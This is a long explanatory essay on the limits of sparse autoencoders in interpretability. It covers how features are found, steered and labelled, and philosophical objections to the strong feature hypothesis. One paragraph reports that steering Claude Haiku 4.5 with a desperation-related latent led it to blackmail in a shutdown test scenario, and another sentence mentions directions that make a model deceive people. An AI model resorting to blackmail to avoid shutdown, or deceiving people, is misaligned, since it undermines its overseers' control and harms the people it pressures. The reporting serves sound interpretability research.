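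The third example is a smaller version of the coloured shapes from the last section, with two colours and two shapes. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately, so that latents for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" would match the model's computation. A dictionary of the four combinations is the same size, and the sparsity penalty again favours it because each object needs one active latent instead of two. Adjusting the penalty's weight probably won't help. One could design an SAE to learn colour and shape separately, but only by knowing in advance that the model uses them that way.

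The last example concerns the way networks approximate functions. An MLP with ten neurons receives a number x and has to output x². A ReLU neuron can only produce a straight line with a kink in it, so the network has to add several together. For x between 0 and 10, these weights work well:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2 ReLU(x − 9)

The sum is exact at whole numbers and never off by more than 0.25 in between. At x = 3 the neurons have the values (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output depends only on the neurons' position along one direction, (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changes along the nine directions at right angles to it don't affect the output. For example, adding 2 to the first neuron and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the output at 9. But all ten neurons vary with x, and their values alone don't show which direction determines the output. An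 SAE would describe the bent path that the activations follow, probably with latents for different ranges of x.

In a network this small, a researcher could find the direction by looking at the output weights. A larger layer might have 40,000 neurons and compute 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. Each neuron would then take part in 20 functions on average, and the weights would no longer single out one direction. An SAE would find several latents near each function. All of them would look somewhat related to the function's task when a researcher read the examples they fire on, so the mistake would be hard to notice.

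### Replies to the argument

Some critics think the choice between "red square" and "red" is harmless, because a researcher who knows how "red square" and "red circle" each affect the output also knows how redness affects it. The Apollo researchers answer that the same defence would work for raw neurons. Neuron values contain everything in the activation, with no reconstruction error, and every feature is some combination of them. If a description only had to be convertible into the right one, nobody would need an SAE. The critics reply that people can read "red square" and can't read a list of neuron values. That seems right, but critics who argue this way are defending SAEs as a translation for human readers and giving up the claim that SAEs find the model's own parts.

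SAE training also doesn't always favour combinations. Suppose each scene contains k colours and k shapes, and a combination latent is active whenever both its halves are present. Separate latents then need 2k active entries, and combinations need k². With one colour and one shape, the combinations are sparser (1 against 2). With two of each they tie at 4, and with three the separate latents are sparser (6 against 9). The Apollo researchers raise this case themselves, and add that the sparser dictionary needn't be the one the model uses in either case, since combinations might be convenient for the computations in later layers.

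A more constructive reply is to look at what happens downstream. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons shows how much a small change in each neuron would change the output. This gradient is (1, 2, 2, …, 2) for every x above 9, and for every other x if one includes the output weights of inactive neurons, so it reveals the important direction. Steering and ablation could similarly expose latents that only describe the data. The Apollo researchers agree that such information helps, but say that relying on it concedes their point, because if one has to know how the model uses a layer to find its features, then decomposing the layer in isolation doesn't find them.

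The argument isn't decisive, as they acknowledge. The examples prove that activations alone can't determine which features the model uses, but they are thought experiments, so they don't show how often the latents of real SAEs fail to match those features. Researchers also still need activations. A classifier's weights might reveal exactly how it separates A from B, but whether the classifier is safe depends on what A and B are, and researchers have to look at data to find that out.

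### Changing a latent to see what happens

An activation h equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, ε:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Each d is a latent's direction in the dictionary. A researcher ablates latent j by subtracting its contribution, zⱼdⱼ, and steers with it by adding (c − zⱼ)dⱼ, which sets zⱼ to a chosen value c. Leaving ε in place ensures that nothing else changes. If the model's answer changes, the latent's direction matters to later layers, at least on that prompt.

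However, the effect of an ablation can come from the dictionary instead of the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a simple case where every activation is a multiple av of a single direction v. An SAE can rebuild these activations perfectly from two latents that tilt away from v on opposite sides, because their components perpendicular to v cancel. If each latent makes an angle of 80 degrees with v, both have to be about 2.9 times as active as a single latent along v would be. Removing both produces a squared error of a², but removing only one produces an error of about 8.3a², almost all of it perpendicular to v. This second error grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. A TopK SAE has no penalty on large activations, so training does not discourage this solution. A researcher who ablated one of the two latents could see a large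 effect and conclude that the model depended on that latent, when most of the effect came from the perpendicular component that the ablation had added.

The best direction for detecting a feature can be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a model represents politeness by the direction (1, 0) and formality by (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. A text that is formal but not polite has the activation (0.6, 0.8), so measuring along the politeness direction gives 0.6 when it should give 0. Measuring along (1, −0.75) corrects the error, because formality then contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and politeness still contributes 1. But adding (1, −0.75) to the activation would raise politeness by about 1.56 and lower formality by about 0.94. Changing politeness alone requires adding (1, 0). The directions for detecting and changing a feature coincide only when the features are at right angles, which is impossible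 for all features at once under superposition.

A second reason for a mismatch is that some latents respond to a concept in the input while others make the model express it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that these are different latents. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a model asked for the colour of grass in one word had two latents active on the same token, in similar layers. Both fired on text about green and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

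The two latents differed in their connections to later ones. Anthropic ranked these connections by the weights between latents, adjusted for how often the latents are active together. The first latent fed into latents for numerical colour codes, and the second fed into latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that the first latent should matter for a question about colour codes. When the question was about the hexadecimal code for green, inhibiting the first latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

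Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, in each of which only one changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group from most to least likely to do so, and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), with 0.5 expected from guessing. Opus scored 0.457 when given the examples that most strongly activated each latent. Adding the words that the latent directly promoted barely helped (0.446), but adding its downstream connections instead improved the score to 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. In a group of five, that means ranking the right latent at about 2.4 on average, against 3 by guessing. Ten groups is a very small sample, and Anthropic ask readers to treat the result like a remark at a lab meeting. The result still fits the Apollo argument, because how a latent behaves on its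 inputs was little help in identifying which of several similar latents the model was using, and information about later layers helped somewhat.

The same method picked out a latent that, when used for steering, made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns that it faces a shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several latents related to desperation, this one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Steering with any of the others did not lead to blackmail.

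### What an intervention leaves unproved

Results like these show that a direction can control an output, but not that the model normally uses it. In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, the claim that activations predict refusal is *associational*, and the claim that changing the activations alters how often the model refuses is *interventional*. *Counterfactual* claims rank above both in a hierarchy from the causal inference researcher Judea Pearl. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for example that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

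Averages can't establish the third kind of claim. If steering a feature raises refusals from 40 to 70 out of 100 prompts, 30 prompts could have switched from compliance to refusal while the rest stayed the same. But the same average would result if all 60 prompts that the model had answered switched to refusal and 30 of the refusals switched to compliance, in which case "refusal feature" would be a poor name. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with and without the change, which they can't do with a patient in a drug trial. They still have to choose what else to hold fixed and which value to substitute, and Joshi and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem to determine when activation patching correctly answers a counterfactual question. A result for one prompt also may not hold for the next.

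A direction that reliably produces refusals might mix several concepts, might be one of many that work equally well, or might act by a route the model doesn't normally use. Before concluding that the model uses it as a variable in its computation, we would want it to pass the earlier tests for side effects and for a constant role, and to combine predictably with other interventions. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attributed much of this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

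### Whether concepts can be changed one at a time

Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering one concept leaves unrelated concepts unchanged. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences, each with known values for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A typical sentence was "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." They could correlate any two values in the training data, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

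The SAEs separated the concepts well by the usual correlational measures. Most latents tracked no more than one concept. Each concept was spread over many latents, though, and predictions of a concept kept improving as latents were added, up to at least ten. If the latents also control the concepts separately, steering with one that tracks a concept should change that concept and little else.

For each value, such as "past tense", the researchers picked the latent with the greatest estimated influence on it and set that latent's activation to five times the highest level it had reached in the training data. They used small classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how the probability of every concept changed. *Selectivity* was the size of the intended effect divided by the sum of the effects on all the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve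 settings for which they report it, and 0.62 in the twelfth. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values of other concepts, so the average side effect was roughly half the size of the intended one. Some latents scored much higher, up to 2.74.

The classifiers could detect each concept without confusing it with the others, so the model seems to keep the information separate. The low selectivity is therefore evidence against single SAE latents as units of control, but not clear evidence that the concepts are entangled in the model. The test was also unusually harsh because it set latents to five times their normal maximum, a level few reach in ordinary use, though the study did try other strengths. It also covered only four concepts, in template sentences that are very different from ordinary text.

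Side effects are less of a problem if one can predict them. Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects, measured in log-odds. If the effects add, a latent that raises positive sentiment by 1 and another that raises it by 2 should together raise it by 3. The sums predicted the actual changes almost perfectly, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00, so the latents did not interfere with each other, even though each affected several concepts. Two parts can therefore occupy separate regions of activation space without having separate functions, and a lack of overlap between two features or circuits isn't enough to show that they are independent.

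Additivity may not extend far beyond this setting. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measured how well the effects of changing single latents predict the effect of changing a group of them together. For steering on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, adding up the single effects left an estimated residual of 0.64. Including interactions between pairs reduced it to 0.39. The study also compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma 3 1B on three simple behaviours. How well an SAE reconstructed the activations was a poor guide to whether its latents behave as separate parts under intervention, since it hardly correlated with errors in the predicted sign of a combined effect (−0.11 to −0.01). The study's own measure of how well single effects combine correlated more strongly with those errors (0.27 to 0.43).

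### The part an SAE fails to reconstruct

When Mueller and colleagues steered, they added the reconstruction error ε back in, so the model received everything the SAE had missed. Inserting the reconstruction without ε makes the model's predictions considerably worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes measuring this damage by how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts equally badly. The more common measure compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero, which is so destructive that even poor SAEs look good. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reconstruction errors can make a model perform like one trained with only 10% of the compute.

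The errors aren't random noise either. In one set of early tests, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the errors are surprisingly predictable from the activation. A linear function of the activation accounts for about half the variance in the error vector and over 90% of its size, according to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. The linearly predictable half probably contains features that the SAE could learn but hasn't. The other half is harder to explain, and a larger SAE might not remove it.

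*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a 2025 study from a project at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, examined what the errors do in one task. Gemma 2 2B had to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a plural verb ("go") rather than a singular one ("goes"). The researchers kept about 16,000 examples on which the model was confident and measured how strongly it preferred the right verb. They expressed the results as *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's preference that survives an intervention. A score of 1 means the model does as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than when average values replace all its activations.

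*What is the functional role of SAE errors* replaced the errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, so the named latents could hardly do the task without the errors. With the errors still ablated, restoring about 25 of the most important latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the setup. Most of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through later latents that the SAEs do capture, including one for a plural subject. The paper's summary describes the damage as completely repaired, but this is true only of a variant in which the researchers set the errors to zero and restored 100 latents.

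The favoured explanation is that the model builds up a feature such as "plural subject" over several layers, and that the SAEs, each trained on one layer, capture only the finished version and leave the partial versions in their errors. The errors might instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or redundant ones left over from earlier in training. A commenter suggested that removing the errors might simply push the activations into a range where later layers don't work properly. This can't be the whole explanation, because copying an error from a singular sentence into a plural one made the singular verb more likely, so the errors carry information about the particular sentence. The researchers hoped to decide between these explanations with a dictionary trained on many layers at once, but couldn't get it to train well. Under every explanation except the commenter's, a list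 of what the latents do omits some of the variables that the model uses for a simple grammatical task.

### Training on what the model does next

If single-layer activations don't contain enough information, one can train the SAE on the model's output as well. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and compared the resulting next-word probabilities ŷ with the originals, y. Their *end-to-end* SAE minimises

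L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ × (sum of the latents' activations)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The model's weights stay fixed. The loss doesn't require the SAE to rebuild the activation, as long as the model's predictions stay the same.

The SAE might then produce the right output by a route the model never normally uses, for example by learning a direction that happens to trigger the right answer in a later layer. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third type, which also has to keep the activations of all later layers close to their original values. The table compares SAEs of each type on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The last column shows how much each SAE increases the model's loss, which is 3.139 without an SAE.

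| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the others to preserve the model's predictions equally well, so much of what it had learned was of little use for those predictions. This is the best evidence that the Apollo argument applies to real models. The worry about new routes was also justified. After the plain end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers were far from their normal values, and training with another random seed produced quite different latents. The version with the extra terms avoided both problems, and its latents were at least as easy to describe as the standard SAE's. The main drawback of end-to-end training was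 that it took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

End-to-end training handles the x² example well. A single latent along (1, 2, 2, …, 2) preserves the output exactly, so adding latents for the nine useless directions would not lower the loss. The SAE could also drop the "mansion" latent, because the price depends on only one combination of floor area and bedrooms. End-to-end training doesn't help with the red squares, because separate and combined latents both reconstruct the activations perfectly. The model's output is the same with either, and the sparsity penalty still favours the combinations.

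A *transcoder* instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a sparse set of latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents this as a way to study how features interact through an MLP in general, not only on one prompt. In the x² example, a transcoder doesn't have to represent the ten neurons, so the useless directions disappear. But it still needs several latents to approximate the curve, and the Apollo researchers doubt that an ordinary transcoder would produce a single latent for x². A transcoder can also learn latents for a curve that exists only in the data. If an MLP just rotates the x–y plane and passes both numbers on, a transcoder can predict its output with latents for stretches of the curve, even though the MLP applies the same rotation to every point in the plane.

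Because a transcoder replaces a computation, it can also get the mechanism wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data, and the transcoder learned a latent that fires on p and outputs p. This let it handle p with one active latent instead of three, although the original network had memorised nothing. If the first number in p drops to 0.5, the network outputs (0.5, 1, 1, …), but a latent of this kind could lower all three numbers together and give (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …).

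Olah's partial remedy is to penalise differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the original layer's, so that each output depends on the same inputs in both. In the toy model this removed the memorised latent, though some of the remaining ones were still slightly off. It may not work as well in real models, where superposition adds small derivatives that a transcoder probably shouldn't copy. Olah also distinguishes a transcoder with the wrong mechanism, which misleads its users, from one that describes the right mechanism in an unnecessarily complicated way, which only makes their work harder. Many small latents along a curve could belong to the second category. Whether "red square" does depends on whether it still predicts the model's behaviour on an object that wasn't in the training data, such as a red triangle.

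Tools that cover several layers at once could in principle recover the partly computed features that SAE errors may contain, but so far they often don't. *Crosscoders* learn one dictionary for many layers, but *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers effectively drive each latent of a standard crosscoder. *Cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents read from one layer and can write to all later ones, can hide intermediate steps in a computation. Suppose a model computes in one layer whether a and b are both present, and in the next whether c is present too. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single early latent that fires when all three are present and writes the result directly to the later layer. This gives the same answer and is sparser than two latents in sequence. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found such shortcuts in a small network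 whose true computation was known, and found that common sparsity penalties encourage them. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

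## How features get their names, and the charge of reification

Training an SAE produces directions and activations but doesn't name them. To name a latent, a person or a language model reads text that activates it and describes what the examples have in common, which yields names such as "Einstein" or "plural subject". Critics accuse the field of reification mainly because this step turns a summary of some examples into the name of a thing inside the model.

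### How a latent gets its label

SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated labelling. People can't inspect that many, so language models do most of the labelling. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a fairly careful procedure. The researchers took about 500,000 tokens of text from articles and recorded where each latent was active. They ranked each latent's activations by strength, then collected up to ten examples from the top and five from each quarter of the ranking. Each example consisted of the token where the latent was active and up to 32 tokens before it. A language model then described the examples in one sentence.

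A second language model received only this sentence and excerpts from a fresh set of articles, and rated how likely each excerpt was to activate the latent. The latent was active in up to 50 of the excerpts and inactive in another 50. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random active excerpt above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect label gives 1.

Other groups vary the procedure. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten texts that activate the latent and ten that don't, and instructs it to consider the words before each active token as well as the token itself. In an older scoring method, which Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt describe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, the second model predicts how strongly the latent will fire, and the score is the correlation between the predicted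 and actual strengths. None of these methods takes into account the latent's effect on the model's output.

### Good scores for bad labels

A label can score well and still be far too broad. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens out of a million, all of them words for cheese, and its label is "food", which fits 20,000 tokens. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts, the label fits all the active ones. It also fits about one of the inactive ones, since only 19,000 of the other 999,000 tokens are about food. The second model therefore gets 99 out of 100 right. But in ordinary text, the latent would be inactive on 19 out of every 20 tokens that fit the label.

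Harder test excerpts can expose the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to 50 excerpts in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. For the cheese latent, many of these excerpts would probably be about other foods.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) instead generates new passages that ought to activate a latent and measures how often they do. Eight latents had label scores above 0.9 but did not fire on any of their new passages. For three of the eight, the test may have caused the failure, because the passages began with the words meant to activate the latent. Other scores were too low. When the researchers examined a sample of latents that scored 0.6 or lower but responded to at least 80% of the new passages, most looked interpretable.

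Scores also favour latents that are easy to describe. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* thinks this is why SAEs trained on random networks score so well, since a language model can easily predict activity from a label like "active on this token". A dictionary full of trivial latents can therefore have a high average score.

Labels tend to be too narrow when they are based only on the strongest activations. Lewis Smith, who was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team when he wrote *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, noticed this while studying how small Pythia models process relative clauses. Several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly suggested more specific roles. Weak activations can also hide unrelated meanings, as Anthropic's researchers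 acknowledged in 2023. Ronge and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama 3.1 8B, where a latent labelled as being about climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens. Its strongest examples may well have been about the climate, but the label leaves out nearly everything the latent responds to.

The choice of text also matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, recall a 2021 study of BERT, an older Google language model. The sentences that most activated one neuron formed a convincing pattern, but the pattern vanished in another dataset, where quite different sentences activated the neuron most.

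Even an accurate label may fit many latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. About 82% shared their label with at least one other latent, and 101 latents across 18 layers were labelled "plural nouns". McCann estimates that the labels lack about a third of the information needed to identify a latent. Picking one out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits, so the missing third amounts to choosing among about nine candidates. Some of this repetition is harmless, since a network may carry the same information about plural nouns through many layers. But a researcher who reads "plural nouns" on a diagram can't tell which of the 101 latents it refers to, or whether they all have the same function.

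Some researchers now filter out bad labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to reject latents whose examples don't belong together and to reject vague labels such as "things" or "context words". This leaves better labels, but the rejected latents still contribute to the SAE's reconstruction, so the remaining labels describe only part of it.

### Checking individual labels

Ronge and colleagues used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents for each of its 32 layers, to test labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They accepted that a latent represents a concept only if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. The automatic scores test at best the first condition.

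Some labels passed both tests and some didn't:

| Label | Where the latent was active | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | On coffee words in English, German and Japanese | Increasing it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee |
| Expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness | On words such as "grief" and "sorrow" | Increasing it produced a sad story about the best thing that ever happened to the narrator |
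| References to coffee | On "coff", including in "coffin" | Decreasing it led the model to write "casket" instead of "coffin" |
| References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | On "exposure" in any sense | Decreasing it removed the word from a text about photography |

In the last two rows, the latents behaved consistently but the labels were wrong. The latent for "coff" responds to a piece of spelling and influences the same spelling in the output. In the terms Williams and colleagues borrow from philosophy, o4-mini had described the content wrongly, but the vehicle was still good.

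Context caused other errors. A latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels distinguished five latents in one layer that were all labelled as being about coffee. They wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and compared the latents' responses after rescaling. Only two of the five lists got the strongest response from the latent they were written for. On the list for drinks, the drinks latent scored 0.48 and another coffee latent scored 3.38.

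Steering sometimes went wrong even when the label seemed clear. When the researchers turned up a latent for tennis slightly, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at twice that strength. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths. The tennis result is weak evidence of a fault, though. The model chose its words partly at random, and the researchers fixed the random seed, so a small change in the probabilities could have changed the choice from baseball to soccer even if the probability of tennis had risen the most.

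Ronge and colleagues present these cases as examples, not a representative sample, so nobody can infer from them how many of the million or so labels are wrong. But they do show that a reader can't tell a good label from a bad one by its wording. Two latents in other layers had exactly the same label as the "coff" latent, and all three behaved differently.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Better labelling could correct many of these mistakes, but it would not answer Smith's objection, because a network might contain parts for which no label of this kind would be right. Smith starts by distinguishing two versions of the *linear representation hypothesis*. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions in its activation space. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them do.

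Smith accepts the weak version and considers the strong one speculative. Researchers often also assume *monosemanticity*, meaning that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without reference to the rest of the network. If both the strong version and monosemanticity were true, a big enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Smith calls this view the strong feature hypothesis. Few researchers defend it outright, but anyone who judges an SAE by how many of its latents people can label from example texts is assuming monosemanticity.

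A loop counter would violate that assumption. A computer program may use a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step, and a network could use a direction in the same way. The count would be essential to the computation, but the texts that required it might have no subject or grammatical form in common. A labelling model would find no pattern in them, or would pick out an accidental one. Smith offers the counter as a plausible case and doesn't claim that anyone has found one in a language model. (Researchers do seem to have found latents for the nth item in a list, but those count something in the text.) Researchers could still interpret a counter by tracing which parts of the network set it and which parts read it, much as Anthropic used downstream connections to distinguish two similar latents for "green". The label would then be based on the latent's place in the computation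 rather than on the texts that activate it.

Smith draws a more general conclusion from Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word is, for most purposes, its use in the language. By analogy, the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, which may differ between inputs. The Pythia latents could track singular and plural nouns in relative clauses and also have a narrower role in the texts that activate them most. No further fact would make one of these roles the true one, and a single label for the whole dataset would mislead even if it described the strongest examples perfectly.

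Naming a feature can also postpone an explanation. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with an "Arabic feature" explains little, because the feature might respond simply to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might depend on grammar, which would be far harder to explain. Similarly, if a model is said to understand a concept because its feature for that concept is active, we still need to explain how the feature understands the concept. Adding another feature to read the first would only raise the same question. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the idea of a little man inside the head who watches what the eyes see and would need another little man inside his own head.

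An explanation that doesn't appeal to understanding avoids the regress. Later layers multiply an activation by their weights, which requires no interpretation. If a researcher can show which inputs produce the activation and how it changes the output, the explanation needs no homunculus. The regress therefore shows that a feature's label explains nothing by itself, but it doesn't show that directions lack causes and effects.

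### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's other main argument, against the strong linear version, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett criticised the assumption that a system can only use knowledge if some part of the system explicitly stands for it, as a formula in a spreadsheet does. Knowledge can also be *tacit*, meaning that the system's behaviour fits a rule that isn't written down anywhere inside it.

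Smith explains this with chess. A player, human or machine, probably has some internal representation of the board. But the player still has to work out which moves are legal, now on the internal board instead of the real one. An internal rulebook would need further machinery to apply it. The explanation eventually has to end in parts that simply respond in the right way.

A knight has 336 possible moves on an empty board, counting each pair of start and end squares. A network could learn them separately, so that a knight on b1 raised the scores of a3, c3 and d2, and likewise for every other square. It would follow the rule perfectly without any part that represented the L-shape. The rule would be in the weights, and an SAE would also have trouble finding it, because latents describe what varies between activations, and knights move the same way in every game.

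AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a real example. Its neural network evaluates positions, and researchers can read some strategic considerations from its activations. But much of the program's strength comes from searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because a long search gave that move better results on average, the reasons for the choice may not be represented in any single place. Smith doubts that language models contain a literal search of this kind, so AlphaZero shows only that a system can work this way.

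Researchers usually look for features first and then for the circuits that connect them. If tacit knowledge is common, this may get the order of explanation backwards. Smith suggests that circuits could be primary and that features could be by-products they sometimes leave in the activations. For example, a knight circuit might produce a direction for "this square is attackable" or nothing that anyone could name.

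The argument doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. Researchers can steer models with directions for many concepts, and even a tacit rule can be easy to use for prediction. For example, anyone can predict a calculator's answers from arithmetic without knowing how its chips represent numbers. For Smith, the main question is whether a researcher wants an example or a guarantee. Finding a direction that makes a model deceive people proves that this route to deception exists, but a failed search proves little, because an organism can pursue a goal such as reproduction through many separate behaviours without representing the goal.

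Smith later reviewed the essay and judged that its argument had been right and that the title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. Smith considers the regress fatal to any version that includes monosemanticity. A version that treats directions as the network's basic internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, seems more defensible, though Smith remains sceptical of it. The review describes the strong feature hypothesis as once extremely widespread and now much less so, and recommends SAEs more for exploration and debugging than for finding a model's true variables. The review is one researcher's opinion of their own essay, and it rests on the philosophical argument and a change of mood in the field, not on a decisive experiment.

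### Two objections from outside the network

A more radical argument starts from the history behind the things a language model learns about. Kings exist because of a long history of conflicts, such as those between farmers and the bandits who robbed them. Texts preserve scattered fragments of that history, and each fragment changes the weights a little during training. On this view, nothing forces the fragments to come together in one part of the network. An SAE might find a feature for the word "king" or for sentences about royalty, but this would be a feature of language, and what makes a king a king would not be in the network at all.

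The conclusion about scattered fragments doesn't follow. A pattern that involves thousands of neurons can still be a single direction under a different choice of axes. There is also reason to expect training to bring fragments together in the activations, even if they remain scattered in the weights. Many different predictions depend on whether a passage is about a king, and working this out once and sharing the result takes less capacity than working it out separately for each prediction. The argument is more convincing about content. A direction that changes the probability of "his majesty" shows that the model distinguishes certain texts, but showing that the direction stands for kings rather than ways of writing about them would take more evidence.

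Hendrycks and Hiscott object on grounds of scale, because they regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no part has alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people can only grasp an explanation about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture everything the model did, the model could presumably have been much smaller. An explanation that short has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

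Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a project in which DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, the parts the researchers had found performed worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep much of their behaviour after losing whole layers, and they would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called *representation engineering*.

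Williams and colleagues reply that looking for mechanisms doesn't commit anyone to favouring the smallest parts, because they hold that no level of description is more real than the others. Representation engineering faces the naming problem too. Someone who identifies a pattern as "honesty" has to show that the name fits, just as someone who labels an SAE latent does.

This reply answers the charge of reductionism better than it answers the worry about compression. Meteorologists have large-scale variables, such as pressure and temperature, that follow known laws. Interpretability researchers are still looking for equivalent variables in neural networks. They can often explain one behaviour on a limited range of inputs in far less detail than a description of the whole model would require, but they then need to find out where the explanation fails. The rare cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott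 care about are likely to lie outside that range.

### Patterns that are real because they predict

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett defended a position between the view that features are objects inside the network and the view that they are only labels. He held that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, even if the description needs a list of exceptions. Two people can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and both patterns can be real.

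Listing which 1,000 of the million tokens activate the cheese latent takes about 11,400 bits. Someone who can recognise the 20,000 food words, and knows that all 1,000 are among them, needs only about 5,700 bits to specify which ones. On this view, the label "food" isn't simply false, because it picks out a real though noisy pattern, but "cheese" picks out a much better one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also connect explanation with compression, but they require more than brevity, since a zip file is shorter than the original and explains nothing. A good explanation has to make the data understandable and help predict new cases, as the equation of a pendulum predicts its future positions. It also has to be what they call *explanatorily* faithful, which means that it produces the same outputs as the model (*behavioural*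 faithfulness) and that its intermediate states match the model's activations layer by layer. They think a model has a unique ideal explanation of this kind, so they are less tolerant of rival descriptions than Dennett. They admit that the field depends on the unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

The single-token latents of random networks show why the extra requirement is necessary. Their labels compress their activity very well, but the patterns they describe come from the text. For a latent to be a real part of the model's computation, its description has to shorten an account of how the output changes when the input or the activations change, which labels based only on activating examples were not designed to do.

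### What it takes to call a part a mechanism

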